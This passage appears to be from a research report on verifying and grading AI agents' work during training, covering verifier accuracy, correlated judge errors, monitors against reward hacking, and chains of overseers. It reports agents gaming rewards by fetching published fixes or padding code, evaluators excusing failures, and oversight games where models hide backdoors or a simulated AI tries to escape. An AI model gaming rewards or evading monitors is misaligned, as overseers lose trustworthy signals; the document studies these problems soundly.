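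Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at verifying solutions, as the co-improvement argument predicts. But solutions from stronger models were harder to check. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The strength of the training signal, a − f, could therefore be at most 0.17 for the stronger model.

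Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips. Strong models tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, and it found fewer as the solvers improved, which supports this explanation.

The drop from 68% to 17% happened when the agent improved and the verifier did not. A developer would normally upgrade the verifier too, but how much that helps depends on how hard the problems are. On medium-difficulty problems, verification improved almost linearly with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two accuracy rates levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two fields it barely improved.

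A likely reason is that the verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems their own answers were frequently wrong, so they rejected correct work. In the hardest group, about 39% of the wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. A verifier that solves the problem again loses most of the advantage checking is supposed to have over solving.

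Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. Neither helped much with judging strong models or with very hard problems, so the two were about equally useful there. Verification was very useful for weaker models. On a set of fairly easy problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

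The models in the study are now old. The best models in 2026 would easily solve many of its "hard" problems and may detect subtle errors far better. The pattern could still repeat with harder problems, since the study defined difficulty by how often its own models failed. The solutions were also much shorter than agent work, and the verifiers had no tools, whereas a verifier that can run code doesn't have to spot every mistake by reading.

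### Getting more from weak verifiers

A developer who can't find one good enough verifier could combine many mediocre ones, but would need to know which to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree, so it needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

Suppose verifier 1 has acceptance rates a₁ and f₁, and verifier 2 has a₂ and f₂. If their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, then

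P(verifier 1 accepts) = pa₁ + (1 − p)f₁

P(both accept) = pa₁a₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂

The developer can count both left-hand sides from the verdicts and estimate p from the small set with known answers. Three verifiers give six such equations and six unknown rates. Weaver uses the same idea with more verifiers, discards the poor ones and finds the rates that best fit all the equations. It then combines the verdicts into a probability that each answer is correct.

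The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B produce 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and used 33 open models as verifiers.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver came within 4.2 points of a perfect verifier, a strong result given that its individual verifiers were unreliable. The plain average barely improved on the first attempt. But on a difficult set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver scored 72.1%, compared with 81.0% for a perfect verifier. The answers were also short, and Weaver selected among finished attempts rather than training an agent that could learn its weaknesses.

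The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Suppose half the outputs are correct, and two verifiers each accept 80% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the equations above would imply that both are perfect, because independent verifiers could agree that often only if neither made mistakes. Adding more verifiers would expose the problem only if they made different errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

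### Do models make the same mistakes?

Good models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. One such measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

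(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such models that match on 94% of questions would score (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to also account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident each model is. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

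The researchers also found that judge models favour similar models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a problem for the co-improvement argument, because a judge built from the agent's successor is likely to be similar to the agent.

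Using a model from another company doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do accurate models in general. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

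For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of statistical information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives 1.4 for these three judges and 3.5 for a panel of ten judgments from older open models, with an average correlation of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula measures information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote. A majority vote of the three commercial models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. On a set of safety questions, the vote scored 68%, below the models' average of 71%.

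Other tests point the same way:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best single judge.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.
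- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge built specifically to make such decisions.

Some of this similarity may come from errors in the tests. If 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, every judge that gets those questions right will appear to make the same error. That would matter a lot for judges that seem to err only 8% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the reference answers made little difference, but they checked this for the older panel, which makes many more mistakes of its own. The correlation between the commercial models also hardly changed when they adjusted for how difficult each question was for the older models.

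Combining models can also help even when they share errors. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no unsupervised method of combining answers could recover that knowledge, but it reports only a majority vote, and Weaver shows how much better a weighted combination can be. Mixing strong and weak judges can help too. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six commercial ones, the panel's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on one set of questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the other. The weaker models made more mistakes, but their mistakes were different from those of the stronger models. A developer who replaces every judge with the newest model would lose that benefit.

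### The Qwen team's evaluator for whole programs

The most detailed account of co-improvement in practice comes from the team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models. Their report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), argues that generating complex code has become easier than verifying it, and that no fixed reward stays useful as an agent improves. It judges verifiers by three criteria:

- Scalability: a developer can produce enough verdicts for training at an affordable cost.
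- Faithfulness: the verdicts reflect what the user really wants.
- Robustness: the verdicts stay faithful on varied outputs and when an agent is learning to exploit them.

Most verification methods meet two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. Judge models are scalable and can be faithful, but agents learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale.

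For long tasks, the team built an evaluator agent to grade entire programs written from a description. It turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and gives a pass rate for the checklist and an overall score. To check these scores, the team used 104 tasks based on existing software projects. Several models had written up to four versions of each program, and the team used the original project's tests, which the evaluator did not see, as an approximate ground truth.

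The team revised the instructions to correct recurring faults in the first evaluators. The last column shows how often the revised evaluator chose the version that did best on the hidden tests.

| Fault | What the evaluator did | Correct choices after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy evaluation | Read the code without running it, or wrote a few trivial tests | 57.9% |
| No end-to-end check | Tested single functions in programs that failed as a whole | 63.9% |
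| Role confusion | Repaired the program before grading it, ran the program's own tests, or excused failures | 62.4% |
| Context overload | Read so much code that it lost track of what mattered | 67.4% |

The team then added many more rules and prohibitions, and the figure fell to 59.6%. They called this over-specification and went back to the previous version.

A better underlying model also helped. With the same instructions, the evaluator chose correctly 54.5% of the time when built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 62.6% on Qwen 3.6 Plus, 67.3% on Qwen 3.7 Plus and 70.4% on Claude Opus 4.7. The 4.7-point gain from Qwen 3.6 to 3.7 fits the co-improvement argument, though results with Qwen 3.7 varied by about 10 points between runs. These figures come from a fixed set of programs, so they show that verifiers improve but not whether they keep pace with improving agents.

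Choosing the best of four is also easier than deciding whether a program is good enough. The team treated an overall score of 8 as a pass. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the evaluator, the programs that passed averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the hidden tests. Qwen 3.7 was much better than DeepSeek at choosing the best version, but the programs it passed scored slightly lower on the tests.

To test whether the evaluator's judgments were useful for training, the team had one of their strongest models write thousands of programs and then grade them. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.41 before this training, to imitate different selections of the programs.

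| Training data | Number of examples | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| Everything, without the evaluator | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With the same amount of data, the evaluator added 1.91 points, but training on all the data worked better, though it took more compute. Random variation could account for much of the evaluator's gain, because the score of the model trained on all the data fell from 23.14 to 21.15 and then rose to 24.75 at successive checkpoints. The team's approach would face a harder test if the smaller model could learn to exploit the evaluator, but that model only imitated finished work and so had no opportunity to learn this.

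### Keeping up with new tricks

*The Verification Horizon* includes reinforcement learning on shorter software tasks, where reward hacking became a problem. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access where a task did not need it. Some agents still looked for the published fix. They retrieved existing solutions in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would encourage agents to do this more often.

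The team added a monitor that works alongside the tests in a repeating cycle:

1. It records each agent's commands, internet access and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns.
2. Training reduces the reward for attempts that match a pattern.
3. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
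4. The team adds any recurring new trick to the list and continues training with the updated monitor.

Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests by a monitored trick fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In training without the monitor, the raw pass rate could keep rising even as honest performance got much worse towards the end.

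This is good evidence that updating a verifier during training can prevent a collapse. However, the figures depend on the monitor to identify cheating, so a trick missing from the list would count as an honest success. The rise in passes without a known trick is encouraging but can't rule that out.

Other parts of the study suggest that verifiers need better access to evidence as much as they need greater intelligence. When a judge graded web pages from code and screenshots, models learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser didn't have this problem. The team also trained on 125,528 records of engineers using a coding assistant, treating replies such as "no, revert it" as negative feedback. This raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. User feedback has the advantage of coming from the person who wanted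 the work, but a customer who receives a six-week project may reply only once and may not notice hidden faults in the work.

### Who notices that the verifier has fallen behind?

In its work on whole programs, the Qwen team learned from hidden tests that extra rules had made the evaluator worse. Without those tests, the longer and stricter instructions would probably have looked like an improvement. Truly open-ended work has no hidden tests, so a developer needs another way to detect such a decline.

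A rising reward or agreement between several judges would not rule it out. A reviewing agent that reads transcripts can spot another agent downloading the answer, but an uninteresting research question or a plausible but mistaken conclusion may leave no such trace.

The developer could ask experts to review a sample of the outputs the verifier accepted. In the example at the start of this section, about 9% of accepted outputs were wrong before training and 78% on the new tasks. Reviewing ten accepted outputs from the new tasks would almost certainly reveal a change that large. A smaller rise, such as from 9% to 15%, would take about 200 reviews to detect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level.

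The experts would have to sample new tasks separately. Suppose 90% of the agent's work consists of mastered tasks and 10% of new ones, with the rates given in the example. Nearly four-fifths of the outputs the verifier accepted on new tasks would be wrong. Over all tasks combined, only about 8% of accepted outputs would be wrong, slightly fewer than at the start, so the verifier would appear to be keeping up if the experts looked only at the average.

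If each review takes a day, 200 reviews after each of ten updates would take 2,000 expert days, compared with 8,000 to grade every rollout in the earlier project example. The experts' verdicts could also help repair the verifier, as the hidden tests did for the Qwen team. Improving the verifier alongside the agent could therefore greatly reduce the expert time needed, but the developer would still need a lot of it, and more whenever the agent moved on to a new kind of work.

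This also assumes that experts can see what the verifier missed. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot because the reasoning around them is coherent, but they tested only other models as verifiers. It is unclear whether a specialist with a day to check a six-week project would catch more of those mistakes, and the answer may change as agents improve.

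## Can stronger models grade the long work of weaker ones?

A developer who can't afford expert graders could use a clearly more capable model to score the agent's rollouts. The stronger model wouldn't have to supply a solution, and the agent would train on the scores. Supporters expect a weak agent to find few of a much stronger grader's mistakes.

### A large model grades a small one

Researchers at Meta have tested this on mathematics. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't reliably check, because people can write the same formula in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which includes the same study, reports that when OpenAI's o3 and a standard checking program disagreed on 168 answers, o3 was right in 94% of them.

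The method has four steps:

1. The small model writes 16 answers to each of many problems.
2. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each answer correct or wrong.
3. Qwen3-32B practises grading on 18,774 of these answers and earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label.
4. The small model attempts its training problems in groups of eight rollouts and learns from the 32-billion-parameter grader's verdicts.

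The table shows how accurately each grader judged the small model's answers, and the model's average score on five mathematics contests after training with that grader. In the third column, a − f is twice the accuracy minus 1, assuming that half the judged answers were correct.

| Grader | Accuracy | a − f | Small model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6% | 0.13 | 38.8% |
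| Qwen3-1.7B, after grading practice | 56.9% | 0.14 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 0.41 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, after grading practice | 81.1% | 0.62 | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, after practice and with the reference answer | 92.4% | 0.85 | 43.2% |

Better graders mostly produced better students. Reward models that give a number without first reasoning did much worse, reaching at most 36.1%. The small model also improved on physics, from 15.6% to 18.8%, although it trained only on mathematics.

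The first grader in the table was barely better than chance, yet its student still improved. This is evidence against treating Gupta and Joshi's 81% accuracy threshold as a general rule. However, Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of wrong rewards, since one of them also improved when 40% of its rewards were flipped. Seeing the reference answer made the grader much more accurate but didn't help the student, so grading errors were probably no longer limiting the student's progress.

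Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the grader must be sufficiently more capable than the model it trains. Size alone isn't enough, because a Llama grader with 8 billion parameters raised the score only to 35.7%. But the 1.7-billion-parameter grader was both equal to the model it trained and poor at grading, and the experiment doesn't show which caused the weak result. This matters for the best models, which might grade their equals quite well if a grader mainly needs to be good in absolute terms.

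The researchers also found that a grader should practise on the current outputs of the model it will train. When Qwen3-32B practised instead on answers from a Llama model or the larger Qwen3-8B, the student scored 41.1% and 40.4% respectively, less than with no grading practice. These differences are small, and scores on individual contests rose in some cases and fell in others.

Other evidence suggests that outputs change quickly during training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that after an assistant was fine-tuned, only 70% of one set of training labels and 34% of another still applied to its new answers. A grader that practised on an agent's old work may therefore need fresh examples. Labelling 18,774 six-week projects at one a day would take experts about 75 years of working days, and the labels would then start to go out of date.

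The tasks in the Meta study were still very different from multi-week work. Every mathematics problem had a right answer, and the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text, partly so that the grader could read each one in full. They also trained the small model on open-ended chat, but there it graded its own answers, so the study doesn't show how much a stronger grader helps when there is no right answer.

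### What catching up is worth

Meta's experiment used a 120-billion-parameter model to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to grade a much smaller one. The obvious objection to relying on stronger graders is that a developer with the world's best model can use it to improve its other models, but has no stronger model to grade the best model's successor.

So grading by stronger models is mainly a way for followers to catch up. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, gives a rough idea of how much followers could gain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the open-weight models had been four months behind since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months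 and 7 points.

The lag depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then the best closed model scored 60. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of open models may exaggerate it on private tests.

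If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, a four-month lag is slightly more than one doubling and a seven-month lag is nearly two. Suppose the leading models can finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the same lag applies to long tasks. Followers could then finish tasks of about 10 to 19 hours. Closing that gap would be very valuable to followers and their customers, but a six-week project takes 240 hours, which would still be out of reach for both groups. Grading might not close the whole gap, because followers may also have less computing power or poorer data.

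### Strengthening a grader without a better model

The leading developer needs a grader that is better at judging work than the agent is at doing it. The grader and the agent can share the same model if the grader has other advantages. Suppose an agent does six weeks' worth of work on why customers cancel a subscription, and delivers its data, code and a report.

The simplest advantage is more computing time. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the small model on chat, they varied how many judgments its eight rollouts received. Scoring each rollout alone takes eight judgments, while there are 28 possible pairs to compare and 56 possible groups of three. The trained model's win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 5.3% with individual scoring to 8.5% with pairs and 10.1% with groups of three, but in creative writing its win rate was highest with pairs.

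With more time, a grader could read all the code for the cancellation study and compare eight versions of the study closely. Doing this for a thousand projects would take a lot of work, because it would mean 28,000 pairwise comparisons, each between two six-week projects. The comparisons would also only rank the versions, so if all eight mistook failed card payments for deliberate cancellations, the winner would too.

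Tools give the grader facts it can't get by reading the report. It could rerun the analysis, recount the customers and confirm that quoted interviews exist in the data. The Qwen team's judge became harder to fool when it could click through a web page. But rerunning the code won't reveal that the customers who agreed to interviews were unusual, and the grader can't quickly repeat a six-week price trial.

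Several independent reviews can divide the work. For example, one can check the statistics and another the choice of customers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a healthcare system that arranges AI reviewers in levels, like nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower levels absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing them harmed safety more than any other change the researchers tested.

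The benefit of using several reviewers depends on them missing different flaws. If each of three reviews independently finds half the flaws, together they miss 12.5%. If the underlying model can't recognise 30% of the flaws, and each review independently finds half of the rest, three reviews miss about 39%, and more reviews by the same model can't bring that below 30%. Copies of the agent may also review its work too generously, since models tend to favour their own outputs, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

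Telling one reviewer to argue against an agent's final report may help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges heard either a single model defend an answer or two models defend opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with a single model than with two when the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judges were people, many errors arose because the single model obscured relevant evidence. An agent's final report has the same weakness, since a single author selected the evidence. A reviewer arguing against the report can point out missing evidence only if it notices the omission.

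A grader that sees the finished result can also judge early decisions by their consequences. Suppose that in week two the agent excluded everyone who cancelled within a month because their records were incomplete. That might have looked sensible, but the grader may see from the finished study that it removed most of the cancellations and reversed the main conclusion. The grader still can't see what would have happened if the agent had pursued another explanation, though, and it still has to decide whether the final conclusion is right.

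The last advantage is information hidden from the agent. In Meta's study, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter grader was right 56.6% of the time without the reference answer and 70.6% with it. The untrained 32-billion-parameter grader was right 70.3% of the time without the answer, so giving the smaller grader the answer improved accuracy about as much as using a model almost 19 times larger.

The cancellation study has no reference answer, but the developer could hold back the latest three months of data and test whether the agent's explanation predicts them. She could also plant a known error in the data and see whether the agent reports it. Someone has to prepare these checks for each project, and they cover only what that person thought to hide. The held-back data could test a forecast of cancellations but not a recommendation to cut prices, because nobody has tried the lower price.

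Hidden information and tools seem the most promising of these advantages because they provide facts the agent doesn't have. Extra time and extra copies mostly make better use of what the model already knows. None of these advantages shows the grader whether it was worth spending six weeks studying why customers left.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The supervisor may not need to be stronger. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the students could surpass their teachers, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 outperforming GPT-2 on language tasks after training on GPT-2's labels. But the students did not reach their full ability. If a teacher scores 60%, its student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% after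 training on correct labels, the weak labels have recovered half of the possible gain.

Researchers have since tried to explain the effect and improve on it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes it to knowledge the strong model already has, which the weak labels help bring out. It studies the effect in reward models, which is encouraging for the frontier problem because an older grader might be able to train a newer, better one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that a classifier trained on one science test could partly predict which questions in other subjects a strong model could answer. A developer might use such predictions to ignore weak labels on questions the strong model can already answer.

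For six-week projects, the success of weak supervision depends heavily on whether the strong model already has the necessary judgment. If initial training gave it a good sense of which research questions matter, a weak supervisor might bring that out, but weak labels can't supply it. A supervisor used to short tasks would also face unfamiliar work, the kind of change between training and use that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

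### A chain of graders

If each model can supervise one slightly stronger than itself, people could grade the first generation of models, which would grade the second, and so on. No grader would have to be stronger than the model it grades.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled such chains as a series of games between an overseer and a usually stronger model that tries to evade it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then

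P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent and 1 in 11, or about 9%, against one rated 400 points higher. A model's rating as an overseer can differ from its rating as an evader. In the theory, both ratings stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off when extra ability stops helping. General ability here means a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

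The researchers ran four games between pairs of models and used the results to estimate how well a chain would work if its final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
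| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the results for the other games, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The estimates assume the best number of links for each game, but the researchers tested only single links and calculated the results for multiple links.

A chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Shorter steps make each link safer but add more places to fail. Suppose that both kinds of rating rise by one point for each point of general ability, and that the final model is again 400 points above the first overseer. The formula then gives these results:

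| Links | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Overseer has no advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Splitting the capability gap between overseer and model into smaller steps helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. A chain of overseers therefore can't help with work that is as hard to check as it is to do.

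More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the overseer than those from less capable models. This result is more encouraging than the headline figures, but the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' ordinary mistakes are harder to catch.

These games also differ from grading for training. The evaders were told to deceive, and a single escape counted as failure, whereas training can tolerate many random errors in the reward. So the success rates are probably too pessimistic for training on ordinary work. But the games also leave out how a model gradually adapts to a fixed grader during training, which is what makes training against one risky.

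Work published in 2026 does little to settle how chains perform on long projects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the finding that success falls as the gap grows, and adds that stronger debaters improve model judges' accuracy only modestly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a method for supervising agents in use, not for training them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still calls for studies that follow oversight across successive models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight protocols in production.

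### How losses build up

Even if no model tries to deceive its grader, a chain can gradually lose sight of what people wanted. Suppose experts value 100 qualities in a research project, and each link preserves 95% of the qualities that the previous one rewarded. If the loss is the same at every link and nobody restores what is missing, the share left after five links is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. To have 95% left after five links, each would have to preserve about 99%.

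Graders' errors partly cancel if they go in different directions. For example, one generation might give slightly too much weight to statistics and the next slightly too little. If each link adds an independent error of about 5 points either way, the typical total after five links is 5 × √5, or about 11 points, compared with 25 if every error went the same way. Errors are less likely to cancel when each grader learns from its predecessor's verdicts, because the graders will tend to share the same preferences.

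Correction from outside the chain would help more. If experts restored half of the missing qualities after every link, the share of qualities remaining would level off at about 95%, however long the chain became. They could do this by repeating, for each generation, the kind of sample reviews described earlier.

Losses grow from one link to the next when agents learn to exploit them. Suppose the first grader gives slightly higher scores to confident prose. The next model learns to write that way, then becomes a grader and treats overconfidence as normal. If the first link lost 5% of the standard and each later link lost 1.5 times the percentage lost at the one before, about 48% of the original standard would be left after five links.

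The experts' judgment may weaken too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may approve plans because they read fluently, and that training on those approvals can favour plans that are easy to skim. Experts would then restore fewer of the missing qualities, even though more would need restoring.

A developer who compares each grader only with the one before it could easily miss the decline. In the first example, every comparison would show that 95% of the standard had survived, even though by the last one almost a quarter of what the experts originally wanted had gone. To see the full loss, she would have to test every generation against fresh expert judgments of six-week projects.

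## Can an agent learn from self-critique or self-play?

A chain of graders still needs experts to restore what it loses. Some researchers hope to use far fewer experts by having the agent produce its own reward, through self-critique (grading its own outputs) or self-play (setting tasks for copies of itself or competing with them). Neither method seems to add anything the model didn't already have, so it isn't obvious why either should help.

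### How a model can learn from its own ratings

A language model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. It can also rate outputs, for example by scoring them. If the ratings are a better guide to quality than the probabilities, training the model to produce highly rated outputs more often will improve it without outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening.

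In a simple version, each round of training multiplies an output's probability by its rating, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × rating / (sum of old probability × rating over all outputs)

Suppose the agent in the cancellation study usually reaches one of three conclusions, and the true cause is failed card payments. The table shows two rounds of sharpening, first with sound ratings and then with a confident error.

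| Conclusion | Probability at the start | Sound rating | Probability after two rounds | Mistaken rating | Probability after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | 50% | 2 | 9% | 8 | 94% |
| Failed card payments (correct) | 30% | 8 | 87% | 2 | 4% |
| Missing feature | 20% | 2 | 4% | 2 | 2% |

In both cases, the model becomes more consistent and its average rating of its own work rises. Only an outside check would show the developer which case applies. Sharpening also can't help with a conclusion the model never generates, because a probability of zero multiplied by any rating is still zero.

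*Self-Improvement in Language Models* argues from the success of earlier self-training methods that models often have "hidden knowledge", meaning they can recognise good outputs they seldom produce. A developer could use this knowledge without training by sampling many outputs and keeping the highest rated, but would have to generate many samples every time. Training makes the good output likely on the first attempt.

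### Unfinished computation and missing facts

Sharpening works best when the model needs only more computation. A model that answers a long sum immediately may get it wrong, but the question contains all the information it needs, so it can work through the steps, notice the error and learn to take the steps next time. However, an agent can't work out by reflection what a former customer would say in an interview that nobody has held.

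Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the true cause of the cancellations, M everything the model has to go on (its weights and the data it has read), and Z any critique it computes from M. If I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; M)

A critique can make the information in M easier to use but can't add to it, whereas a database query or an experiment can.

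A six-week project needs both computation and facts. Self-critique should find many contradictions between chapters, since that only takes computation. But someone has to go and find out whether customers would stay at a lower price. The value of the research question is harder to classify, because it depends partly on what experts care about, and the model may have learned some of that from their writing. Self-critique might draw out this knowledge, or it might reinforce the most common view in the training text.

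### Early failures and trained critics

The title of a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, summed up a common disappointment. Many systems at the time just asked a model to criticise its answer and try again. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that the second attempt alone can account for gains that people attributed to critique. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and gets a second attempt whenever a perfect checker detects a failure, accuracy rises to 64% even if the critique is empty.

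That result belongs to a period when models had little or no training as critics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found the same weakness at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They then trained the weakness away, using proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that no simple program can grade:

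1. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. A verifier practised scoring these proofs without reference solutions. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
3. A "meta-verifier" learned from further expert scores to judge whether the flaws a verifier reports are real. Its verdict then counted towards the verifier's reward, because otherwise the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason.
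4. A prover learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. It also had to assess each of its own proofs.
5. The improved prover wrote proofs that were harder to check, which became practice material for the next verifier.

In step 4 the prover's reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-assessment)

A prover that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it explains exactly why the proof fails, but 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the prover does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits.

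To produce the new labels that step 5 needs, the verifier wrote several independent analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw they reported. A proof received a 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. Otherwise, it received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

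If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repeated reviews by any one model, including the verifier, won't find a kind of flaw that the model can't recognise. A proof with that kind of flaw will receive a 1, and the next verifier will learn that such proofs are correct, so the confident error from the table will be repeated with each generation.

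The final model, which both writes and checks proofs, still solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. The model used a lot of computation, with 64 proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision.

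Mathematics is a favourable case because experts mostly agree on whether a proof works, and a formal proof checker could in principle settle any dispute. A critic trained this way would probably also be able to judge the parts of a research project that resemble a proof, such as the step from the reported results to a conclusion. But it would need expert-scored projects to start from, and scoring a six-week project takes far longer than scoring a proof.

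### Judging actions after the episode ends

Hindsight can help a grader judge early decisions, and it may also help an agent criticise its own actions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* with decision models. These models choose among given options or answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and don't write text. One of them, JEV, first played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

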